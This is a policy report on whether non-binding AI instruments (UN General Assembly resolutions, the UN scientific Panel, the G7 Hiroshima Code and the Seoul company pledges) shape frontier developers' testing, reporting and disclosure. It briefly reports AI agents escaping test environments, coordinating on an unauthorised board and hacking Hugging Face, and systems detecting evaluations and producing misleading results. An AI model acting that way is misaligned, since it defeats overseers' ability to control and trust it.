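# How non-binding international and national AI instruments affect the safety practices of frontier developers

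## What soft law is, and what it means for it to shape a company's conduct

Soft law consists of texts that state how actors should behave but create no legal duties or penalties. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that create enforceable duties. In recent years, governments have helped create a good deal of soft law about AI, of four main kinds. The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a code of conduct in 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI systems (the Hiroshima Code). Some states and regions publish digital rights charters, which declare people's rights in digital life. Companies also sign pledges, usually at a government's invitation, as they did for the White House in 2023 and at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

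Binding rules are much scarcer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed rules on the risks of general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found only 22 percent of the provisions in binding law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes developers' voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. That was close to true for a couple of years, which is why non-binding texts are worth studying. It is now an overstatement, because the EU and California both attach legal duties to the safety policies that developers used to publish by choice, as *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out.

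### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places international arrangements on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to others, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. The three vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, is moderately precise and expressly not binding.

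Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal define soft law as whatever falls short on at least one of the three scales. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt that definition and note that it includes binding treaties so vague that the parties keep almost complete discretion. Many lawyers prefer a plain line between binding and non-binding texts, and some deny that soft law exists, on the grounds that law binds by definition. Shaffer and Pollack attribute the disagreement to vantage point, since a judge has to decide after the event whether a text binds, while a negotiator can adjust it on all three scales beforehand.

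This report uses the narrower definition of soft law given at the start, which covers only texts without legal force, so every soft text scores zero on legal obligation. A broader definition would include vague statutes, which still expose a company to regulators and courts. If a company changed its conduct in response to such a statute, nobody could separate the effect of the words from the effect of that exposure. The other two scales are still useful because soft texts differ a lot from one another.

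| Text | Addressee | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI (March 2024) | Mainly states | Very low | Almost none |
| Hiroshima Code (2023) | Organisations that develop the most advanced AI | Low to moderate | Slight: the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, collects companies' own reports |
| Spain's Charter of Digital Rights (2021) | Mainly public authorities | Low | Almost none |
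| Seoul company pledge (2024) | The companies that signed | Uneven | None |

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* in 2024. The Assembly often declares norms in firm language, but Abbott and colleagues note that it has no formal power to legislate.

The Seoul pledge is the odd one. Sixteen companies signed it in May 2024, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has the wording. One clause is so precise that anyone with a calendar can check it: each signatory undertakes to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Another looks severe. The companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no third party has the authority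 to rule that a company has crossed one. Abbott and colleagues describe this as the usual fate of imprecise norms wherever courts and agencies are thin on the ground: the actors whose conduct is at issue do the interpreting. (They had states in mind. A company pledge lies outside international law altogether, but the scales carry over well enough.)

### Who the text addresses

The addressee of a text is the state, company or public authority whose conduct the text is meant to change. In its 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly mainly addresses states. It encourages member states "where appropriate", and other stakeholders "where applicable", to promote safe AI by, among other things, encouraging effective measures for testing AI systems before deployment. This request is indirect and gives engineers at an AI company no specific task. In the one paragraph that opens with the private sector,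 the Assembly encourages companies to obey the laws that already apply to them and to act in line with the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

A text like this affects a company only through some further step. A parliament can pass a testing statute, a ministry can copy the resolution's terms into a purchasing contract, or a government can invite companies to sign a pledge of their own. A company could also decide, unprompted, to treat the resolution as addressed to it. Any of these steps may never happen, and when one does, it becomes harder to tell how much the resolution contributed. If a state passes a testing law two years after the resolution, the developer tests because of the law, and crediting the resolution requires evidence that it influenced the parliament.

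National texts have the same problem. Schwab and colleagues found that 46 percent of provisions on assessing systemic risk place the duty on a public authority rather than on anyone it regulates. No jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. By their count, none of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer, so these governments write rules about models that companies in other countries build. The G7 and the governments behind the company pledges addressed developers directly, which is the main reason to expect more from those texts than from a resolution.

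### The developers and the practices at stake

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The signatories in Seoul defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the category moves as models improve. California's 2025 law, SB 53, instead uses a numerical threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model (a large, general base for other systems) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

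The tests for what counts as a frontier developer give different results for some companies. Mistral AI and Cohere both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, but according to the outside estimates that Schwab and colleagues use, neither has trained a model above California's compute threshold. Signing a frontier pledge is therefore poor evidence that a company works at the frontier, and an average across all signatories can reflect companies to which the pledge barely applies.

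A safety norm is a practice that developers treat as expected of them. It is not the same thing as a text. Developers can share a norm that no government has written down, and governments can write down a practice that no developer feels any pressure to follow. Six practices matter most:

- Capability testing means running a model through tasks to learn whether it could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. The Seoul signatories undertake to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
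- A risk threshold is the level of danger that a company declares intolerable unless it can add adequate safeguards.
- Protection of model weights is a matter of security. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model.
- Incident reporting means telling a government, other developers or the public when something has gone wrong. The Seoul text has no clause on it as such. The nearest is a promise to give outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities.
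- Publication covers the company's safety policy, its models' abilities and limits, and its test results. In Seoul the companies kept an exception for sensitive commercial information.
- Outside review brings in independent evaluators or governments to test a model or to check the company's account of itself. One Seoul clause has signatories explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company whose honest answer is "not at all" satisfies that clause, although elsewhere in the pledge it affirms external red-teaming (letting outsiders attack a model to find its faults).

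Several of these practices are set out in a frontier safety framework, a policy in which a company publishes which risks it tests for, what level of risk is too high and what it will do if that level is reached. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Zhu counts twelve developers that have published one. A developer that signed the Seoul commitments now has two documents to live up to, the commitments and the more detailed framework it wrote itself.

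### Uptake, compliance and causal influence

"Influence" can be taken to mean uptake, where a company adopts a text's language; compliance, where it does what the text asks; or causal influence, where it does so because of the text. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, quoted by Shaffer and Pollack, distinguished the last two for treaties. Compliance is only a match between a rule and someone's behaviour, while an effective rule is one that led to the behaviour. Abbott and colleagues left effects out of their definition of legalization for a similar reason. If a rule counted as hard only when actors obeyed it, nobody could ask whether harder rules produce more obedience.

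Corvane, an invented company that trains frontier models, signs a pledge at a summit in May. By autumn its website has a safety framework full of the pledge's vocabulary: severe risks, thresholds, mitigations, red-teaming. Anyone counting phrases would record uptake. The framework promises that, before any release, Corvane will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. But Corvane brings forward the launch of its November model and runs those tests three weeks after customers get access, which is a failure of compliance. It runs its hacking tests on time, but the pledge doesn't deserve credit for them, because Corvane had run the same tests on its two previous models at the insistence of a bank that buys from it.

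If Corvane had run every test on time out of old habit, it would have complied, but the pledge would not have influenced its conduct. Conversely, a developer that tested for nothing before it signed and now tests for two of the four listed risks is out of compliance, but the pledge may well have changed what it does.

Each of the three needs its own evidence, and the evidence gets harder to find. Reading documents is enough to establish uptake, but this is also why uptake proves so little, since organisations often decouple the formal policies they display from the work they do, an old finding in sociology that Zhu applies to AI developers. Establishing compliance requires knowing what happened inside the company, and that information usually comes from the company itself. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the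 eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because they came with no criteria for deciding whether a company had met them, and searches each company's public documents for proof. A zero on an indicator can mean that the company did nothing, or that it did what the indicator describes but published nothing about it.

Frameworks add a complication because the company can rewrite them, so the same conduct can violate one version and comply with the next. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75 percent of the material changes weakened or removed a commitment.

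Causal influence is harder still to establish, because it depends on what the company would have done without the text. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, some months after signing, what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed.

If a soft-law text changes a company's conduct, it must do so by means other than court enforcement. One possible means is reputation, since journalists, campaigners and rivals can criticise a company for breaking a public promise. Another is shared vocabulary, because later rules and policies build on terms already in use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of EU legislators adopting the OECD's definition of an AI system. A common list of promises also lets outsiders rank companies, and lets the laggards see where they stand. Inside a company, staff who want more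 testing can point to their own chief executive's signature on the commitment. Companies may also behave well in the hope of preventing a statute, or prepare early for one they expect. Purchasers, including governments, can require suppliers to follow a code and can write its terms into a binding contract. Of these effects, shared vocabulary is the easiest to trace but provides the least evidence about conduct. Arguments among staff could matter a great deal but would rarely become public.

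### Two borderline texts

A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. Portugal's Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Age is hard law because parliament passed it as a statute in 2021, although its title sounds like that of a declaration. A binding text can also contain clauses that oblige nobody to do anything in particular. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a human rights covenant whose parties need only "take steps" towards its goals. Such a clause is soft under Abbott and Snidal's definition, even though the text containing it is still hard law under the plain definition. It is therefore sensible to check whether each clause contains anything a court could enforce against a company.

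The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is soft in form, because no company has to sign it. But the duties it elaborates are in the EU's AI Act, and they bind developers whether they sign or not. Article 55 of the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, although, as Schwab and colleagues explain, doing so earns no legal presumption that they comply; the Act reserves that for formal technical standards. The code therefore meets the definition of soft law but is poor evidence of what soft law can do, because a signatory that follows it may simply be obeying the Act. Safety frameworks in California now raise a similar problem, because the law requires large developers to publish one. Better evidence comes from before those duties applied, roughly 2023 to mid-2025, though even this is imperfect because the AI Act was already in draft when the White House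 collected its first signatures.

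## UN resolutions on AI and the bodies they created

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost any subject and make recommendations about it, but its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget, appointments and the creation of new bodies. On AI, it can therefore set up a panel of forty scientists with three-year terms, but governments can ignore its requests to promote the testing of AI models.

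In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice explained that a non-binding Assembly resolution may still be evidence of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. This depends on the resolution's content and how states adopted it. The Court refused to infer a ban on nuclear weapons from a long series of Assembly resolutions, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The AI resolutions are a long way from becoming custom. Even if one did, custom binds states, so a developer would have no obligation to follow it until a government legislated.

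### Four texts and the strength of their verbs

Diplomats bargain hard over the verbs in General Assembly resolutions, which have a rough order of strength. "Invites" and "encourages" are mild, "calls upon" and "urges" are firmer, and "decides" is for actions the Assembly can take itself. No verb creates a duty for a company, but a firm one shows that the negotiators were willing to press for something.

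The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265 (the 265th resolution of its 78th session), by consensus on 21 March 2024, as Wang Fan of the China News Service reported. The United States led the resolution, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. Most of the text is about using AI for sustainable development. The paragraph on testing before deployment only encourages states to encourage it, so a state could arguably comply by issuing a press release in favor of testing. The same paragraph also encourages states to promote ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities and incidents after release.

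In its firmest request in resolution 78/265, the Assembly "calls upon" states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This request applies to the use of a system, not to its training or release, and nobody is responsible for deciding which risks are undue.

China led resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024 with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills and infrastructure for AI. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, explained the resolution by pointing to the widening gap in AI technology between developed and developing countries. The resolution also calls for a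 fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Fu was urging Washington at the time to lift proposed sanctions on investment in China's AI sector, so this clause looks more like trade policy than safety policy.

States address companies most directly in the Global Digital Compact, a general agreement on digital policy annexed to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. Sweden and Zambia steered the negotiations. The General Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes on 22 September 2024 without a vote on the text, after a large majority had refused to consider a last-minute Russian amendment. In the Compact, states call on the private sector to apply the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, a request that resolution 78/265 had made in weaker terms. They also call on technology companies and developers to carry out human rights due diligence and to counter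 harms from AI-generated content, for instance by building safeguards into the training of models. This last request is concrete enough for an engineer to start work on, but the harms it mentions are hate speech and discrimination, not, say, help with a biological weapon. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* (2025) notes that the Compact carries no enforceable commitments on human rights.

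Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the fourth text, resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The resolution, whose full title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the new bodies. It mentions the private sector once, in a passage where the Assembly encourages companies, along with states, foundations and other donors, to support the new bodies with voluntary contributions and to let the UN publish the amounts. It does not mention testing, though "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is first on its list of topics for discussion.

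| Text | Addressee | Request | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265 (March 2024) | States, and other stakeholders "where applicable" | Promote measures to find and reduce risks before deployment | Encourages |
| 78/265 | States, and other stakeholders "where applicable" | Stop using systems that are incompatible with human rights law | Calls upon |
| 78/265 | The private sector | Obey existing law and follow the UN's business and human rights principles | Encourages |
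| 78/311 (July 2024) | The international community | Provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI | Calls upon |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Technology companies and developers | Carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments | Call on |
| Global Digital Compact | Technology companies and developers | Counter harms from AI-generated content, including through safeguards in training | Call on |
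| 79/325 (August 2025) | States, the private sector and other donors | Contribute money | Encourages |

The General Assembly uses a much stronger verb in resolution 79/325, but applies it to people seeking a UN appointment. It "requires" candidates for the new scientific panel to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests.

### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by experts whom the UN Secretary-General had convened, proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a capacity-building network, a global fund and an "AI standards exchange". The exchange would have been the most relevant to engineers' work, because it was meant to keep track of ways to measure and evaluate AI systems. States took up the panel and the dialogue in the Compact, and resolution 79/325 created only those two.

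The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General picks a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), more than 2,600 people were candidates for the first forty places. The Panel's job is to summarize existing research in one annual report, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in short thematic briefs. The resolution does not entitle the Panel to test a model, inspect a developer or demand a document, so its work on frontier models depends heavily on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish. UN News (2026) describes the Panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

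The rules bar UN employees from the Panel, but company employees may serve as long as they disclose their interests and no more than two members share an affiliation. The two American members are academics, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic (2026). Joëlle Barral, the French member, has led research at Google DeepMind, and Wang Jian, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud business, but neither can commit a company to anything.

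The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners. It lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. At each meeting, the Panel presents its report, and delegates discuss themes but do not vote on standards for developers. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary.

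Some negotiators had wanted a stronger outcome than the final text provides. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from a civil-society project that followed the talks, describes how one clause was weakened. The June 2025 draft provided for a further Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. By July, the plan was for governments to negotiate a declaration instead. The final text provides only for the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Those understandings will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

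Funding is also a weak point. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources", and Global Solutions Initiative notes that the UN office at the centre of this work has only a few secured posts and relies on voluntary funding. The same brief warns that rich sponsors, especially technology companies, could turn donations, the one thing 79/325 asks of companies, into political influence.

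### The exclusion of military AI

The Panel, the Dialogue and the two 2024 resolutions are limited to the non-military domain. This leaves a gap for frontier developers because they make general-purpose models. The UN texts cover a hospital's use of a model to draft letters, but not an army's use of the same model to choose targets.

States discuss military AI separately, in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. In late 2025 the committee adopted a draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United Nations recorded 118 votes to 9, with France, Russia and the United States among those against. The United States voted for a more general resolution on military AI in 2024 but later switched to voting against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text risked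 starting down a path towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

### The end of consensus

The United States reversed its position on civilian AI just as sharply. While Antony Blinken was still secretary of state, James Kariuki thanked the United States on Britain's behalf for its leadership, singling out the first Assembly resolution on AI (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). By February 2026, the United States was trying to stop the Panel that had come out of the same process.

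On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN information centre UNRIC, reports that the United States called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It said the UN should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a concern about where the process might lead.

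Most of the other speakers welcomed the Panel, for different reasons. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, wanted them to have a fair share in shaping the rules. The EU and the UK stressed scientific independence. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it considered the Russian member's links to Russian state institutions a conflict of interest. The result was overwhelming among the states that recorded a position, but only 121 of the 193 member states did so.

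In November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian daily Kommersant reports 42. By the UN's figures, 43 percent of the delegations that voted or abstained supported the draft. Kommersant expected the full Assembly to consider it in December.

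The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI, and it addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant quotes a line on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which closely follows the American-led resolution of 2024. These contents hardly explain the hostility to the draft, and the objections were mostly to procedure. Ireland, for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to steer a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to procedure. The United States argued that the text favoured particular technologies. Zambia, which had helped to steer the Compact, abstained because there was no secure funding to bring the poorest countries to the next Dialogue.

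Neither dispute was about what developers should test, but they weaken whatever authority the UN texts have. Under the Court's 1996 reasoning, resolutions that many states reject carry little weight, and the most determined opponent in February was the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

### What the Panel and the Geneva Dialogue said about frontier models

The Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. The Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) finds that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess them. It cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent.

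The Panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little oversight) will follow their instructions. It also finds that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. This matters for any text that calls for testing before release, because a developer could run every listed test and still draw the wrong conclusions about its system. According to the Panel, the institutions that should provide independent assessments of capability and risk "remain embryonic".

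The Panel also observes that leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed "internally defined risk thresholds". This is a real change in conduct, but it should not be credited to the UN, because the companies set the thresholds themselves and began to apply them before the Panel had published anything. The Panel cites the practice as one reason the world needs independent assessment.

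The Panel writes that dozens of governance instruments already try to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, but that they are fragmented and "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". The UN's own texts fit that description fairly well, since none of them contains a way to check whether anyone has acted on them.

In September the Panel issued a thematic brief that examined a single company's conduct in more detail. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the brief, which concerned an incident in July. A swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

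The first full Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, led its theme on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they write that 170 countries met alongside industry and civil society and found "some common ground", but they name no developer that attended. Industry still had a voice among the leaders, because Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the founders of the Partnership on AI.

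Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want developers to release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds, to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents. These demands are much more specific than any paragraph in the four Assembly texts, but they are the two writers' own views, published in a magazine two months after the Geneva meeting, and no government agreed to them there. They also propose that the UN build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the Hiroshima Code and the company commitments from Seoul.

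### Developers at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of two frontier developers briefed the UN Security Council. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can bind every member state. In 2004, for example, it required all governments to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The Council deals with international security, so it isn't limited to civilian AI as the Panel and the Dialogue are. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto a resolution.

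The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in 2023. According to the United Nations account, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked governments at that meeting to develop reliable ways to evaluate AI systems and warned against leaving development "solely to private-sector actors". The September 2026 meeting, which France convened, was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France argued that the issue belonged before the Council because AI spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

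Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and fast systems for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, a way for states to verify commitments, and notification of incidents that affect global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share full records of what their agents do. The scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident.

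The UN's existing texts provided none of this, more than two years after the Assembly first encouraged testing. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". A sceptic could reply that an executive risks little by asking for global rules when the American government is certain to refuse them.

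Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. He also rejected rapid progress as a reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan (2026), who covered the debate for Xinhua's Chinese service. France's foreign minister wanted states to write common rules within the UN, and China called for shared governance. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue must rest on consensus. Two months later, the Second Committee approved Russia's own draft with 79 votes.

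### Too general for an engineer, or groundwork for later rules

An engineer preparing to release a frontier model needs to know which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to elicit them, what result should stop the launch and who has to be told. The four Assembly texts specify none of this. Resolution 78/265 deals with the whole subject in one subparagraph. The detail in 79/325, which Global Solutions Initiative praises as unusual for a multilateral text, is about the number of panellists and the length of meetings.

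The defence of such texts is that they were meant to prepare the way for later rules, not to guide engineers. A resolution that every state accepts establishes that a subject can legitimately be regulated, and it supplies wording for later, narrower rules. In December 1963, for example, the Assembly unanimously adopted a short declaration of principles on outer space, and by 1967 most of those principles were in a binding treaty. For AI, the defence is especially strong outside the rich world. Global Solutions Initiative points out that more than a hundred countries had largely been shut out of the processes at the G7, the OECD and similar bodies. A parliament in one of them may find it easier to base a testing law on a text its own government accepted than on a code written by seven other governments. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay describe Costa Rica's national AI strategy as anchored in international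 frameworks, so this kind of borrowing does happen, though they don't credit any Assembly resolution.

The space declaration is a weaker precedent for the AI resolutions than it seems. It worked because the United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries launching much, had already agreed on it. The AI resolutions had similar backing in 2024, when the United States and China supported each other's texts, but that mutual support had ended by late 2026.

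Resolution 78/265 also came too late to explain why frontier developers started testing. Companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, eight months before the Assembly mentioned the idea, and the G7 had issued the Hiroshima Code in between. The American administration that collected those pledges went on to lead the resolution, so the pledges more plausibly influenced the resolution than the other way around. The baseline that Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose would repeat the pattern, with the UN giving wider approval to norms that a few governments and companies had written first. That approval could matter a lot for whether the norms spread to new countries.

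The Panel may have more effect on developers than the resolutions do. Its September brief described a failure at OpenAI to every government in the same week that the company's chief executive came to speak to the Security Council. The risk to OpenAI's reputation puts more pressure on the company than a resolution that "encourages" action. The brief still may not have changed what OpenAI did, because the company already had strong reasons to fix its testing environments, including that its agents had escaped from them.

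## The G7 Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its summits. The group addressed its Hiroshima Code directly to developers, although it cannot bind companies. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) points out that most companies that develop advanced AI are based in a member country. Many of the governments that wrote the code could therefore also have legislated for the companies it addresses.

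### From the summit to the policy framework

At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, held under Japan's presidency, the leaders of the G7 (2023) told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body. They suggested that the group discuss governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They did not list weapons or loss of control. The leaders also noted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", a reservation that the G7 repeated in some form throughout the process.

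OECD staff compiled a report on risks and opportunities over the summer. On 7 September, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and published ten possible principles. The G7 leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and the Code on 30 October in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). By then the drafters had added an eleventh principle, on personal data and intellectual property.

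They had also made some of the other principles stronger or weaker. The September draft called for developers to take safety measures and "consider societal risks" before deployment, while the October version called for them to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. The principle on technical standards became weaker, changing from "alignment with" recognised standards to adopting them "where appropriate".

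On 1 December, ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework made up of the OECD's report, the Guiding Principles, the Code and joint projects. Leaders endorsed it five days later, in the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023). The process had taken less than seven months, and the ministers presented it as proof that democracies "can act quickly". The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, was still being negotiated.

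### How the Principles and the Code differ

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* have nearly identical headings and preambles, but the Code has more detail under the headings. For example, both call for internal and external tests, but the Code also specifies when to test and lists seven kinds of risk to consider. It also lists what a public report on a model should contain and describes how to protect model weights.

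The Code is weaker than the Principles in one place. The Principles support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the Code mentions transparency only as one of the measures that good data management "could include".

In December the ministers extended the eleven principles to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* adds a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and cooperation against new risks. The Code still applies only to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", a term the G7 does not define numerically. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the drafters probably left the term open to allow for future advances. In practice, a company slightly behind the leading developers has to decide for itself whether the Code applies.

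The G7 describes the Code as "voluntary guidance". Most of its sentences describe what organisations "should" do or are "encouraged" to do. In a few, organisations "commit" to something, which is odd because no organisation signs the Code.

### Testing, monitoring and reporting

**Action 1** is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the lifecycle. A developer would test its system at several points, especially before release, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. It would fix what they find and keep records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind the system. The tests should pay attention to:

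- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of the law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community

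This list gives engineers much more usable detail than anything in the UN resolutions. But the G7 does not rank the risks or say how to test for any of them, and outsiders learn about the testing only if the developer or its testers choose to disclose it.

Under **Action 2**, developers should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and act on what they find. The G7 also encourages them to "consider" helping users and third parties report problems, for example by paying rewards. Anyone can see whether a company has a reporting form or a reward scheme, and researchers can test its response by submitting a flaw. It is much harder to tell whether the company is monitoring for misuse, because the evidence is in private usage records.

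Outsiders can check compliance with **action 3** more easily than with the first two. Under it, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering safety evaluations, the system's abilities and limits, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming. Readers can see whether the report exists and covers those topics. Those with access to the model can also test some of the claims about its abilities, though they can't rerun the red-teaming on an unreleased version. However, the G7 sets no deadline for the report, and the company decides which releases are significant.

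Under **Action 4**, developers would "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents. They would tell other developers, governments, researchers and the public about matters such as dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, while protecting intellectual property. They would also join or set up bodies that develop shared safety standards. Outsiders can usually see whether a developer has joined such a body, but not whether it has confidentially warned a rival or a ministry. The G7 doesn't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an office to receive the report. Almost three years later, Yoshua Bengio was still asking the Security Council for a common definition of an incident.

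Under **action 5**, developers should disclose, follow and regularly update risk-management and governance policies, and train staff in their duties. A frontier safety framework would cover much of this. Outsiders can easily check that a framework exists, but not that employees follow it. A developer could satisfy action 5 with a policy that contains no risk thresholds, because the G7 doesn't ask for any.

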